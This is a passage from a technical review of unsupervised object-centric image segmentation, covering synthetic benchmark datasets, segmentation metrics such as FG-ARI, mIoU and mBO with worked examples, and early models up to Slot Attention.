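| VarBG | 20,000 images | 3–10 | Plain colours | 60 materials | As ClevrTex, plus uniform colour |
| GrassBG | 20,000 images | 3–10 | As ClevrTex | Always mossy grass | As ClevrTex, plus constant background |
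| CAMO | 20,000 images | 3–10 | Same material as background | One material per scene | Shading and shadows, similar size, no contact |
| OOD | 10,000 test images | 3–10 | 4 new shapes, 25 new materials | 25 new materials | One material per object, similar size, no contact |
| MOVi-A and -B | 24-frame videos | Up to 10 | Simple coloured solids | Plain | Uniform colour, every object moves, rigidity |
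| MOVi-C | 24-frame videos | Up to 10 | Scanned household objects | Real-world images | Every object moves, rigidity |
| MOVi-D and -E | 24-frame videos | 11–23 | Scanned household objects | Real-world images (moving camera in E) | Rigidity, motion of a few objects |

### What the ground truth allows and assumes

The script that generates each scene records where it places every object, so researchers can score a mask exactly, even on a sliver of cylinder behind a cube where a human annotator would have to guess. They can also change one property of the scenes and keep the rest fixed, which they can't do with a collection of photographs.

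Johnson and colleagues used two versions of CLEVR to test whether a question-answering system had learned to associate colours with shapes. In the first version, every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. The second version swapped the two palettes. Spheres had all eight colours in both. They trained their best system on the first version. On the second, its accuracy on the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85 to 51 per cent, while its accuracy on spheres stayed about the same. Since nothing else had changed between the versions, the drop showed that the system had learned which colours went with which shapes.

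Taking the ground truth from the list of placed items allows only one correct way to divide each scene. In ShapeStacks, a tower always counts as several blocks. In ClevrTex, the monkey's head is one object, and a network gets no credit for finding its ears. In Objects Room, the ground truth divides the wall into two halves with a mask for each, so a network that returned the wall as one piece would not match it. Karazija and colleagues mention one variant of CLEVR built for learning about parts and wholes, but the standard sets have only one level. They therefore can't be used to test whether a network has found a natural unit at another level, such as the tower.

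The people who build the datasets often build the models too. In the supplement to *Kubric* (2022), Greff and colleagues concede that a synthetic dataset can inherit the biases of the process that made it, and that easy generation lets researchers make datasets that favour their own method. They hope that researchers will settle on fair datasets through experiment and replication. ClevrTex gives that hope some support, since a separate group built it to expose what CLEVR had made easy.

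### Which sets still separate good models from better ones

Karazija and colleagues judged in 2021 that scores on the datasets with single-coloured objects were already too close to the maximum for a useful comparison. Scores on the harder MOVi sets still have room to rise. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists a best FG-ARI of 74.3 in its undated table *MOVi-C* and 70.6 in *MOVi-E*. *MOVi MC AC* extends the MOVi design with six cameras and up to 40 objects per scene. For a model published in 2025 or 2026, a near-perfect FG-ARI on CLEVR is therefore weak evidence of progress, and a clear gain on MOVi-E would be stronger evidence.

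Even on CLEVR, models score near the maximum only on some metrics. FG-ARI ignores the background, but Karazija and colleagues also measured how well each model's masks overlapped the true ones with the background included. On that measure, the best model reached 66 per cent on CLEVR, and Slot Attention averaged 37 per cent, with large differences between training runs.

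## How object segmentation is scored

Slot Attention's masks on CLEVR score nearly perfectly on one metric and poorly on another because the metrics measure different things. Neither metric can rely on the order of the slots, since the slot that holds a sphere in one image may hold the floor in the next. Each metric therefore compares the predicted grouping of pixels with the true grouping. Before scoring, researchers usually assign each pixel to the slot with the highest mask value there, so that the predicted masks don't overlap.

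### Counting pairs of pixels

The Rand index is the share of pixel pairs on which two segmentations of an image agree, meaning that both put the two pixels in the same segment or both put them in different segments. A poor segmentation can still get a substantial score. For example, if an image consists of two objects of four pixels each, a single mask over the whole image gets 12 of the 28 pairs right and scores 0.43.

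The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the credit that chance would earn. Let N be the number of pairs, A the number that the true masks put together, B the number that the predicted masks put together, and T the number that both put together. If you shuffled the pixels at random among groups of the same sizes, you would expect A × B / N pairs to end up together in both. Call this E. Then

ARI = (T − E) / (½(A + B) − E).

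A perfect match scores 1 and random shuffling scores 0 on average. The score can be negative, as *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) points out.

In the eight-pixel example, each object contains six pairs of pixels, so A is 12. With one correct mask per object, B and T are also 12 and the score is 1. If the model splits one object into two halves, B and T fall to 8 and E is 3.43, so the score is (8 − 3.43) / (10 − 3.43), or about 0.70. If the model merges the two objects, B is 28 and both T and E are 12, so the score is 0.

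Merging two objects lowers the score more than splitting one, both here and in a fuller scene. With ten large objects of equal size, merging two of them gives a score of about 0.90, while splitting one in half gives about 0.97. But in an image with only one object, the score is 0 if even one pixel of the object is assigned to a second mask. This difference may be why critics have criticised ARI for favouring oversegmentation in some settings and undersegmentation in others. Some researchers separate the two errors by computing precision and recall versions of ARI.

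FG-ARI applies this formula only to pixels that belong to objects in the ground truth. Suppose each of the two correct masks also covers four background pixels. Half of each mask is now background, but FG-ARI stays at 1 because it ignores those pixels. It would stay at 1 however much background the masks covered, as long as each object kept its own mask. *The Background Also Matters* (2023) proposed all-ARI, which counts the background as one more group. If the image has sixteen pixels, eight of them background, all-ARI for these masks is 0.18.

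Both versions give large objects more weight, because the number of pixel pairs grows roughly with the square of an object's size. For example, if a scene has two objects of 100 pixels and one of 10, a model that merges the small object into a large one misses a third of the objects but still gets an FG-ARI of 0.91. In all-ARI, the largest region is usually the background, so a model can score well mainly by getting the background right.

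### Measuring overlap

The other common scores use intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. A mask that covers a four-pixel object and four background pixels has an IoU of 4/8, or 0.5.

Scoring a whole image this way requires matching predicted masks to objects. For mIoU, Karazija and colleagues match each true mask with at most one predicted mask, choosing the pairing with the highest total overlap, and then average over all objects and the background. mBO pairs each true mask with the predicted mask that overlaps it best, even if that mask is already paired with another object. The table applies both scores to the eight-pixel example, averaging over the two objects only.

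| Predicted masks | FG-ARI | mIoU | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact mask per object | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One object split into halves | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both objects in one mask | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One mask per object, each with four background pixels | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

mIoU and mBO reward masks that fit closely, and they count a small object as much as a large one. But mBO is lenient about merging, and neither score charges for leftover masks. A model can therefore break the background into many pieces at no cost, unless the average includes the background. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated prediction that captures the foreground well and shatters the background, which still gets an mBO of 0.77. The same comparison lists an all-pixel ARI of 0.86 for one mask over the entire image. The standard formula gives 0 for that case, so its ARI figures need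 checking.

Average precision comes from supervised object detection. A predicted mask counts as a hit if its IoU with a true mask passes a threshold, often 0.5. The scorer ranks predictions by the model's confidence and, moving down the list, plots precision (the share of predictions so far that are hits) against recall (the share of objects found so far). Average precision is the area under this curve. It rewards finding each object once, but ignores how far a mask's IoU exceeds the threshold. Adding low-confidence guesses to the end of the list can raise the score but never lower it. Slot models usually have no confidence values to rank by, which is why *Cycle Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) omits average precision. *xMOD* (2025) instead uses F1 at 50 per cent overlap, which combines precision and recall without a ranking and avoids ARI's bias towards large objects.

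Panoptic quality measures both how many masks match and how closely they fit. It is the sum of the IoUs of all matched pairs, divided by the number of matched pairs plus half the number of unmatched masks, predicted and true. A match needs an IoU above 0.5, so a small change in the masks can sharply lower the score. In the example, if each otherwise correct mask includes three background pixels, the IoU is 0.57 and so is panoptic quality. With a fourth background pixel, the IoU is exactly 0.5, nothing matches, and the score drops to 0. Unlike mBO, panoptic quality penalizes extra predicted masks, so a model can raise its score by discarding doubtful ones.

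### Why Slot Attention gets both 99 and 37 per cent

Locatello and colleagues reported an FG-ARI of 98.8 per cent on CLEVR6, averaged over five training runs and 320 test images. Karazija and colleagues reported an mIoU of 36.6 per cent on CLEVR, with a standard deviation of 24.8. These figures are not directly comparable because Karazija and colleagues trained their own three models, with eleven slots, and used all of CLEVR.

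The appendix to *ClevrTex* gives a fairer comparison because it lists both scores for the same runs. Slot Attention has an FG-ARI of 95.9 per cent and an mIoU of 36.6 per cent in those runs. The more crowded scenes and the different runs can therefore explain at most about three points of the gap, and the choice of score explains the rest.

Most of the difference probably comes from the background. Karazija and colleagues observed that models of this type tend to assign parts of the background to nearby objects. Suppose a scene has six objects, each covering 3 per cent of the image, and a model with seven slots puts each object in its own slot but splits the background evenly among all seven. Each object's mask is then about four-fifths background. FG-ARI is a perfect 1, but mIoU is about 0.20. If the model moved all the background into the seventh slot, mIoU would rise to 1 and FG-ARI would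 not change.

The variation between runs fits this explanation. Slot Attention's FG-ARI hardly changed from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2.4, while its mIoU varied widely. For example, two runs near 22 per cent and one near 65 would produce the reported average and spread. Slot Attention probably gave the background its own slot in only some runs, although Karazija and colleagues don't list the individual runs.

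The choice of score also changes which model ranks first. Of the ten models in the comparison, Slot Attention came first on FG-ARI and seventh on mIoU. SPAIR* had the best mIoU, at 66.0 per cent, but came fifth on FG-ARI with 77.1. SPAIR* confines each object to a box and has a separate network for the background, so its object masks can't spread across the floor.

A model that puts each solid in its own slot, along with some floor, has told the solids apart but hasn't found where each one ends.

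### Cutting the image into blocks

An ARI of 0 means a segmentation is no better than random shuffling, which is a very weak baseline. Shuffling scatters each group's pixels across the whole image, whereas the pixels of a real object lie next to one another. Any division into compact regions will therefore score above 0, even if it is unrelated to the image's content.

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), which introduced DINOSAUR, added a baseline that cuts every image into a fixed pattern of regular blocks, which are scored as if they were predicted masks. Slot Attention often fails in a similar way, by dividing an image according to position alone, so the baseline shows what a failed run of this kind would score.

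*SPOT* (2023), which describes a later slot model for photographs, lists block scores next to published Slot Attention results. PASCAL VOC and COCO are collections of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. All scores are percentages.

| Dataset | Number of blocks | FG-ARI, blocks | FG-ARI, Slot Attention | mBO, blocks | mBO, Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | 11 | 42.7 | 43.8 | 19.5 | 26.2 |
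| MOVi-E | 24 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 20.4 | 24.0 |
| PASCAL VOC | 6 | 13.9 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 24.6 |
| COCO | 7 | 22.7 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 17.2 |

An FG-ARI of 44 on MOVi-C is only one point better than the score from dividing the image into a grid of blocks, though it would look like partial success without that comparison. On the photographs, Slot Attention does no better than the grid on either score, apart from a negligible 0.4 points of mBO on COCO. Scores of 45 on MOVi-E and 12 on PASCAL VOC represent similar performance relative to the grid, because the grid's own score is so different on the two datasets.

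An even simpler baseline exposes a flaw in FG-ARI. *SPOT* reports that one mask over the whole image scores 49.9 on PASCAL VOC, higher than any trained model it lists. Under the FG-ARI formula, one mask scores 0 on any image with two or more objects. It scores 100 on an image with a single object, because all the object's pixels are correctly grouped together. An average of 49.9 therefore implies that about half the images have only one annotated object. The same mask has an mBO of 19.1, far below the 48.3 of the full *SPOT* model.

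### When several divisions are defensible

An annotator has to decide what counts as an object in a photograph. Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, say it is practically impossible to define an object quantitatively from pixels, but they still aim to match human annotations. The paper that introduced DINOSAUR likewise calls the grouping into objects "often somewhat arbitrary", because it depends on scale and level of detail.

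*SPOT* compares two versions of its model on COCO, and the version with the higher FG-ARI (42.5 against 37.8) has visibly worse masks. One fault it lists is covering a horse and its rider with a single mask. This is an error under COCO's annotation, which labels them separately, but grouping them is also reasonable at a coarser level. The other faults, such as splitting a bear into several pieces, could also be defensible if the pieces were real parts like a head or a leg.

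The usual scores cannot distinguish a sensible division at a different level from the annotation from a meaningless one. If an annotator marks a tree as one object and a model returns ten equal branches, each with a perfect outline, the best IoU with the tree is 0.1. Ten arbitrary slices of equal size would also score 0.1. If the tree is the only object, FG-ARI is 0 in both cases. A score that accepted several levels would need annotations of parts and groups as well as whole objects.

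Researchers commonly score segmentation at two levels, the individual object and the category. At the category level, two dogs count as one region. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) reports both, to show whether a model tends to group by object or by category. On COCO, the *SPOT* model has an mBO of 35.0 for individual objects and 44.7 for categories. Category regions are larger and easier to overlap, but the seven blocks gain only 2.7 points at the category level, compared with nearly 10 for *SPOT*. *SPOT*'s masks therefore seem to group by category more than by individual object.

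FG-ARI also has an advantage when some objects are not annotated, because it scores only the pixels labelled as foreground. COCO's annotators outlined only objects from a fixed list of categories, and everything else counts as background. A model that correctly finds an unlisted object therefore loses points on all-ARI, or on an mIoU that includes the background, but not on FG-ARI.

### Criticism and replacements since 2025

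Researchers now commonly distrust FG-ARI but have not agreed on a replacement. Tian and colleagues dropped it as misleading and used mBO and mIoU instead. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) calls it unreliable but still reports it so that readers can compare the results with earlier ones. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) advises caution with ARI results and adds F1, average precision and average recall. *Dual-State Slot Attention* recommends reporting ARI, FG-ARI, mBO and mIoU together, with more weight on mBO and mIoU.

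Overlap scores can also be confusing, because their definitions vary. Villa-Vásquez and Pedersoli warn that papers compute mIoU in slightly different ways, and that including the background can change the result considerably. *SlotMatch* (2025) describes mBO as finding the best true mask for each predicted mask, which is the reverse of the usual definition. This may be only loose wording, but taken literally, it would not penalize missed objects. In the example with two large objects and a small one that the model merged, the usual mBO is 0.67 and the reversed version is 0.95.

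Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, propose a more radical replacement, partly because they found that mask scores predict usefulness poorly. They connect a slot model to a language model and train them together to answer questions about photographs. A wrong answer scores 0. For a right answer, they use gradients, which measure how much small changes in each slot affect the answer, to find the slots that influenced it most. The score is the IoU between those slots' masks and the objects the question was about. A model therefore gets little credit for answering correctly from the wrong slot, or for good masks that don't help it answer.

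Singh and colleagues call this measure attribution-aware grounded accuracy. All eight slot models they tested scored between 11 and 16 per cent on it, although the models answered 60 to 71 per cent of the questions correctly. Some of that gap may come from the attribution method. When they replaced simple gradients with a more elaborate version, the scores of the six models they retested fell by about a third, though the ranking stayed similar. The measure also requires training a large language model for every slot model and questions that come with masks of the relevant objects. It would be hard to apply to a small network trained on CLEVR, where computing FG-ARI and checking the background take seconds.

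## The early models, from Attend-Infer-Repeat to IODINE

Researchers designed the first object-centric models to reverse the process of computer graphics, in which a renderer turns a list of objects into a picture. Each model contains a generative model, which is a simplified renderer that composes an image from parts, and an inference procedure, which works back from an image to its parts.

Most of these models are variational autoencoders, which, unlike plain autoencoders, penalize the amount of information in the latent variables. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, and the decoder receives a random sample from it. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a default distribution called the prior. A slot that stays at the prior adds nothing to the KL term but gives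 the decoder no information, and the term grows as the slot describes something more precisely.

This penalty favours dividing a scene into objects. If two slots each hold half of a red cube, both have to encode the colour red, and the model is penalised twice for the same information. But when every object has a single colour, the penalty also favours dividing the scene into patches of colour.

Yang and Yang (2022), in *Promising or Elusive?*, sort the models into two families. One gives each object an explicit position and size, usually as a box. The other represents each object as an image-sized layer with its own mask. A box keeps an object in one place but fits a floor or wall badly, while a layer can take any shape and so may cover several separate things at once. *Exploiting Spatial Invariance for Scalable Unsupervised Object Tracking* (2019) describes a layer-based network that grouped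 all 36 aliens in the video game Space Invaders as one object. The grouping has some basis because the aliens move together, but a player has to shoot them one at a time.

### Attend-Infer-Repeat

*Attend, Infer, Repeat* (Eslami, Heess and colleagues, 2016) introduced a box model known as AIR. It uses a recurrent network, whose memory of earlier steps helps it avoid describing the same object twice. At each step the network first outputs the probability that the image contains another object, and the model uses this probability to draw a yes or a no. It stops if the answer is no. Otherwise, the network outputs three numbers for the size and position of a window. A small autoencoder compresses the window's contents to 50 numbers and redraws the contents from them, and the model adds the result to a canvas at the same position.

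The number of objects is a trade-off between the reconstruction error, which rises when an object is left out, and a penalty from the prior, which rises with each object added. With the settings Eslami and colleagues used for digits, drawing a white pixel as black adds about 5.6 to the loss, so omitting a digit made of 100 white pixels adds about 556. Suppose the prior gives each further object a chance of 1 in 100. Including one then adds about 4.6 to the loss, plus a penalty for specifying its position and appearance. Including the digit therefore lowers the loss substantially, but a second box on the same digit would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction much. AIR's built-in assumption is therefore that a scene consists of a few compact things, each of which fits in a window and has a short description.

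The yes-or-no choice makes training harder. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in the network's output would change the loss. Moving a window slightly changes the picture slightly, but no picture contains 1.01 digits. For this choice AIR uses the likelihood-ratio estimator, which adjusts the network's output ω in the direction

ℓ × ∂ log q / ∂ω,

where q is the probability the network gave to the choice it drew, and ℓ is the score that followed, with higher being better. This makes a choice more likely in proportion to its score. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because ℓ also depends on everything else the model did. Eslami and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, which is another network's prediction of the score. A choice then becomes more likely only if it turned out better than expected.

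Eslami and colleagues trained AIR on 60,000 images containing zero, one or two handwritten digits, and allowed it up to three steps. It learned to put one window on each digit and never used the third step. They measured how often it counted correctly, but not how well its windows fitted the digits. It was effectively unable to count three digits, which they attribute to the recurrent network having learned that images never contain more than two. A variant called DAIR, whose network receives only the difference between the image and what the model has drawn so far, did much better.

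When trained on single handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, AIR divided each character into pieces resembling pen strokes, whereas on a dataset of digits it had separated out whole digits. Strokes are natural units in one sense, because people drew the characters with them. They are also simple shapes that can be encoded compactly, so the result is compatible with both explanations of why models find objects.

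### The tabletop scenes

In another set of experiments, Eslami and colleagues replaced the learned decoder with the renderer of MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The network output the type, position and rotation of each object, and the simulator drew the scene. To find out how the picture depended on each number, they changed the number slightly and rendered again.

"Attend, Infer, Repeat" first tests AIR on single objects. A network of the same design, trained with labels, had trouble inferring a cube's rotation. A cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so the network couldn't tell from the image which of several angles the label gave. AIR did not have this problem because it could use any angle that reproduced the image.

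The harder scenes had up to three cups, pans and plates on a table. AIR mostly inferred their number, types and positions correctly, and one version also inferred the camera angle. It could interpret some real pictures of plates on a table, although Eslami and colleagues say that reliable transfer to real scenes remained difficult. These results show that a network can learn to infer a known renderer's inputs from an image, but they are not evidence that it would discover cups and plates by itself, because the renderer already contained them as separate objects.

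### SPAIR and SPACE

AIR processes objects one at a time, which becomes slow and unreliable in crowded scenes. Its successor SPAIR lays a grid over the image, and each cell predicts at most one nearby object and its position relative to the cell. SPAIR still processes the cells in order, so that each cell's prediction can depend on the objects already found. The SPAIR* model in the ClevrTex comparison is a later version of SPAIR.

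*SPACE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) processes all the cells at once. Lin and colleagues argue that the cells hardly need to exchange information, because each one receives information about its own neighbourhood and two physical objects can't occupy the same place. SPACE combines the two families by using boxes for the foreground and several layers for the background. Lin and colleagues report that it detects objects about as well as SPAIR and trains much faster.

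The box models assume a typical object size, which the researchers choose, and this choice partly determines what SPACE treats as one object. If the prior favours boxes that are too small, SPACE may cover one large object with several of them, and if the prior favours large boxes, it may miss small objects. Lin and colleagues sometimes added a penalty for masks that touch the edge of their box, to discourage splitting.

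This assumption helps when it matches the data. In scenes from Atari games, the layer models IODINE and GENESIS either missed the foreground or tried to put every object in one layer. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in these games are too small and irregular, and lack the obvious colours and shapes of rendered solids.

### Tagger and Neural Expectation Maximization

The layer models grew out of clustering. *Tagger* (2016) runs several copies of the same network, one for each group of pixels, and refines both the grouping and the reconstructions over about five rounds. It learns by removing noise from images. Greff and colleagues point out that Tagger has no bottleneck and therefore no explicit vector for each object. They estimate that it would need about 600 million weights to handle CLEVR.

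*Neural Expectation Maximization* (2017) describes N-EM, a model that has a vector for each slot and uses a neural network to turn that vector into pixel predictions. Much like a clustering algorithm, N-EM alternates between two steps. It first assigns each pixel to the slots in proportion to how well each slot predicts it, then adjusts each slot's vector to better predict the pixels assigned to that slot. According to *Spatial Mixture Models with Learnable Deep Priors for Perceptual Grouping* (2019), N-EM performs about as well as Tagger with far fewer weights.

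N-EM assumes that a slot can predict the pixels of one object from a single vector, so it groups pixels that are predictable together. This is close to the binding-problem survey's definition of an object. *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization* (2018) extends the model to objects that affect one another's motion. Greff and colleagues could not get either this version or a simpler one to work well on coloured images, so they compared them with IODINE only on black-and-white images.

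### MONet

MONet, by Burgess and colleagues, was one of the first models to separate the objects in CLEVR scenes. Its attention network produces masks one at a time, and its component autoencoder encodes the region under each mask.

The attention network keeps track of the scope, which is the share of each pixel that no mask has claimed yet. The scope starts at 1 everywhere. At step *k* the network looks at the image and the scope, and outputs a fraction αₖ between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask and the new scope are

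*m*ₖ = *s*ₖ₋₁ × αₖ and *s*ₖ = *s*ₖ₋₁ × (1 − αₖ).

The last mask takes whatever remains. This is a stick-breaking rule, because each step breaks a piece off what is left of the stick.

In a model with four slots, the network might output 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 for one pixel on a sphere in the first three steps. The first mask gets 0.1, which leaves 0.9. The second gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves 0.18. The third gets 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, and the fourth gets the remaining 0.09. The four values add up to 1, and the pixel belongs mainly to the second slot.

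The component autoencoder receives the image together with one mask and compresses that region to 16 numbers. It then uses a spatial broadcast decoder, which copies the numbers to every image position, adds the position's coordinates, and outputs a colour and a mask value there. The loss has three parts:

L = −log Σₖ *m*ₖ *p*(x | *z*ₖ) + β KL(slots ‖ prior) + γ KL(attention masks ‖ decoded masks).

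The first part measures how well each slot reproduces the pixels under its own mask. The second penalizes the amount of information in the slots. The third penalizes masks that the decoder can't reconstruct from the same 16 numbers. Burgess and colleagues set both β and γ to 0.5.

MONet tends to divide scenes into objects because it uses the same small autoencoder for every region. A region adds little to the loss if 16 numbers can describe both its appearance and its outline, as they can for a cube or a sphere. The reconstruction term of the loss does not depend on what a slot draws outside its mask, so the decoder is free to complete a partly hidden object. In CLEVR, it often drew the whole solid when another one covered part of it.

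Burgess and colleagues also tested the trained MONet on rooms with four overlapping objects of the same colour on a floor of a similar colour. In the examples they present, MONet separated the objects correctly. It could not have done this using colour alone, although shading and edges were still visible. Its training rooms had contained at most three objects, and it used extra slots for the additional ones.

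### IODINE

*Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) notes that IODINE composes an image in much the same way as MONet. The two models differ in how they infer the slots. IODINE starts with a rough guess for all the slots and corrects them together, whereas MONet processes each object once and doesn't revise its mask.

Its loss includes the probability of each pixel's colour:

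*p*(*x*ᵢ) = Σₖ *m*ᵢₖ N(*x*ᵢ; μᵢₖ, σ²).

Here μᵢₖ is the colour that slot *k* predicts at pixel *i*, *m*ᵢₖ is its mask value, and N is a bell curve centred on the prediction with width σ, which Greff and colleagues set to 0.1. IODINE's formula differs from blending the predicted colours. If one slot predicts black and another white, with equal masks, blending gives mid-grey. Under IODINE's formula, a mid-grey pixel is about 270,000 times less probable than if one slot had predicted grey. The formula therefore favours giving each pixel to a slot that can predict its colour alone.

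Inference takes five rounds on CLEVR. In each round, the model draws a vector for every slot, decodes all the slots and compares the result with the image. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each slot, which indicates how that slot should change. A refinement network receives this gradient, along with the image and the current masks, and outputs a correction:

λₖ ← λₖ + *f*(*z*ₖ, x, *a*ₖ),

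where λₖ holds the means and spreads for slot *k*, *z*ₖ is the vector drawn from them, and *a*ₖ contains the gradient and other inputs.

All the slots start from the same λ, so only the random draws make them differ at first. Once one slot explains a pixel well, the other slots gain little by explaining it too, and the gradients push them toward other parts of the image. In one example, two slots began on the same large cylinder and ended on different objects.

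IODINE assumes that objects are independent and share one format, and that a spatial broadcast decoder can draw each of them from a short vector. When Greff and colleagues replaced this decoder with a more conventional one, FG-ARI on CLEVR6 fell from 99 to 67 per cent, though they had put little effort into tuning the replacement.

Greff and colleagues reported the following FG-ARI scores, in per cent. Shapes is a set of small black-and-white images of triangles and squares.

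| Dataset | IODINE | MONet | Relational N-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR6 | 98.8 | 96.2 | Did not cope with colour |
| Multi-dSprites, coloured | 76.7 | 90.4 | Did not cope with colour |
| Multi-dSprites, black and white | 64.8 | – | 68.5 |
| Shapes | 91.0 | – | 77.6 |
| Tetrominoes | 99.2 | – | Did not cope with colour |

IODINE's lower score on coloured Multi-dSprites comes largely from blurred boundaries, which Greff and colleagues could not explain. On the black-and-white version, its runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 17 points) that the small difference from Relational N-EM means little. Each score is the average of five runs with the settings that gave the highest average FG-ARI, so the researchers used ground truth to choose the settings, although the models trained without labels.

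### Ambiguous pieces and patches of colour

Greff and colleagues also tested IODINE on an arrangement of Tetris-like blocks with three valid divisions into pieces. Because IODINE uses random draws, repeated attempts with the same trained model produced different valid divisions and occasionally an invalid one. MONet's masks involve no random draws, so it gives only one division per image.

Each piece in Tetrominoes has a single colour, so an arrangement can be ambiguous only where neighbouring pieces share a colour. To divide such a region correctly, IODINE must have learned something about the pieces' shapes. However, it had only 17 shapes and orientations to learn, and this example is one illustration, not a measured result.

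In other tests, IODINE still separated the solids in greyscale CLEVR, as Slot Attention did. On Textured MNIST, where both the digits and the background have textures, it reproduced the background but mostly missed the digits. It divided photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used for image recognition, mostly by colour. Greff and colleagues conclude that colour is a strong cue but not a necessary one. They suggest that ImageNet has too little variety of pose, lighting and position for a model to learn objects from scratch.

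A lack of variety may be part of the problem, but Yang and Yang found the same failure on three other sets of real images, each with about 10,000 training images and two to six objects per image. They replaced the backgrounds with a blank and trained AIR, MONet, IODINE and Slot Attention on each set. All four models failed badly, though they did well on three synthetic sets prepared in the same way. A cluttered background therefore can't be the main explanation.

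### What GENESIS and GENESIS-V2 add

MONet and IODINE treat the slots as independent under the prior. This causes trouble if you use them to invent scenes by drawing each slot at random, because nothing prevents two skies, or two solids in the same place. Engelcke, Kosiorek and colleagues (2019), in *GENESIS*, replace the independent prior with one that the model learns:

*p*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₖ) = *p*(*z*₁) × *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) × … × *p*(*z*ₖ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ₋₁).

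In GENESIS, each part of a scene depends on the parts generated before it. After training on images of simple rooms, the model generated the floor and sky first, then up to three objects, then the walls, and the parts fitted together. MONet produced fragments that did not fit together, though Engelcke and colleagues acknowledge that it was never designed to generate scenes.

GENESIS also segmented ShapeStacks better than MONet, with an FG-ARI of 73 per cent against 63, averaged over five runs of each. Because FG-ARI can penalise splitting objects only lightly, the GENESIS paper added a score equivalent to mBO, on which GENESIS scored 60 per cent and MONet 49. MONet's FG-ARI of 63 per cent is far below its 96 on CLEVR6. The experiments differ in several ways, but some of the drop may be because the blocks in ShapeStacks touch.

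A learned prior is in tension with the purpose of slots. Greff and colleagues observe that a model should be able to learn that cars are usually on streets, yet still separate out a car floating in space. GENESIS compromises by putting the relationships between parts into the masks. Once the masks are fixed, each part's appearance doesn't depend on that of the others. GENESIS can therefore learn that blocks sit on top of one another, but it has no direct way to learn that a cup and its saucer have matching patterns.

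*GENESIS-V2* (Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner, 2021) removes this restriction by describing mask and appearance with one vector. It also changes how the model finds objects. GENESIS takes the parts of a scene in a learned order. Engelcke and colleagues suspect that this gives some slots much stronger training signals than others, and that it may explain why such models sometimes put everything in one slot unless researchers limit the models' capacity. A separate study of GENESIS examined this effect.

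GENESIS-V2 gives each pixel a vector and picks a random unassigned pixel as a seed. Pixels with vectors similar to the seed's form a mask, and the model repeats this on the rest of the image, using MONet's stick-breaking rule. It can stop once little of the image is left, so the number of masks can vary from image to image.

Before training, each pixel's vector contains only its coordinates, so the first masks are round patches of similar size. With four masks and a bell-shaped similarity function, a pixel a quarter of the image's width from the seed initially half belongs to the seed's patch. GENESIS-V2 therefore starts with a bias toward compact, blob-shaped objects, and training adjusts the vectors to fit the images. Engelcke and colleagues report strong results on Objects Room and ShapeStacks and promising ones on two sets of real images, one from a contest in which robots pick items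 from shelves.

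## Slot Attention and its results on synthetic scenes

Slot Attention, which Locatello and colleagues published a year before GENESIS-V2, starts all its slots at random values and updates them together, whereas GENESIS-V2 picks its seed pixels one after another. Slot Attention also drops the penalty on the amount of information in each slot, so it trains only on reconstruction error. This made it simpler and much faster to train than IODINE.

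### One round of attention

An encoder first turns the image into a list of feature vectors, one for each position. The model then draws its starting slots from a single bell-shaped distribution, whose mean and spread it learns in training. To measure how well feature *i* matches slot *j*, it computes a score:

M(*i*, *j*) = *k*(xᵢ) · *q*(sⱼ) / √D.

Here *k* and *q* are learned linear maps that turn features and slots into D-dimensional vectors. The dot product of a feature vector and a slot vector is large when they point in similar directions.

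Next, a function called softmax converts each feature's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots:

*a*(*i*, *j*) = exp M(*i*, *j*) / Σₗ exp M(*i*, *l*).

One slot can gain a larger share of a feature only if the other slots lose some of theirs, which researchers describe as competition between slots. The model then rescales each slot's shares to add up to 1, passes the features through a third linear map, and averages the results using the shares as weights.

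Suppose there are two slots and three features, with scores (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Slot 1 gets e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, of each of the first two features and 0.12 of the third. These shares add to 1.88, and dividing by that total gives weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Slot 2 gets shares of 0.12, 0.12 and 0.88, so its weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. Slot 1 mostly describes the first two features, and slot 2 mostly describes the third.

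If slot 2's score for the first feature rose to 2, each slot would get half of that feature. Slot 1's weight on it would fall from 0.47 to 0.33, even though slot 1's scores had not changed. The usual attention in a transformer normalises over the features instead, so slot 1's weights would not change. When Locatello and colleagues tried that version, it did much worse.

A gated recurrent unit, a small network that combines an old value with new input, computes the new slot from the old slot and the average. A second small network then refines the result. The model runs three such rounds with the same weights. In the CLEVR6 examples, a slot may still cover parts of several objects after the first round, but by the second it mostly covers only one.

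This procedure closely resembles soft k-means, a version of k-means clustering in which an item can belong partly to several clusters. *When Slots Compete* (2026), which proposes merging slots, still describes Slot Attention as a learned variant of soft k-means. Locatello and colleagues tested how much the learned parts matter by removing the linear maps, the recurrent unit and the steps that rescale the vectors. FG-ARI on CLEVR6 fell from 98.8 to 75.5 per cent. The simplified version therefore still separated many of the objects, though its encoder could learn features that suited it.

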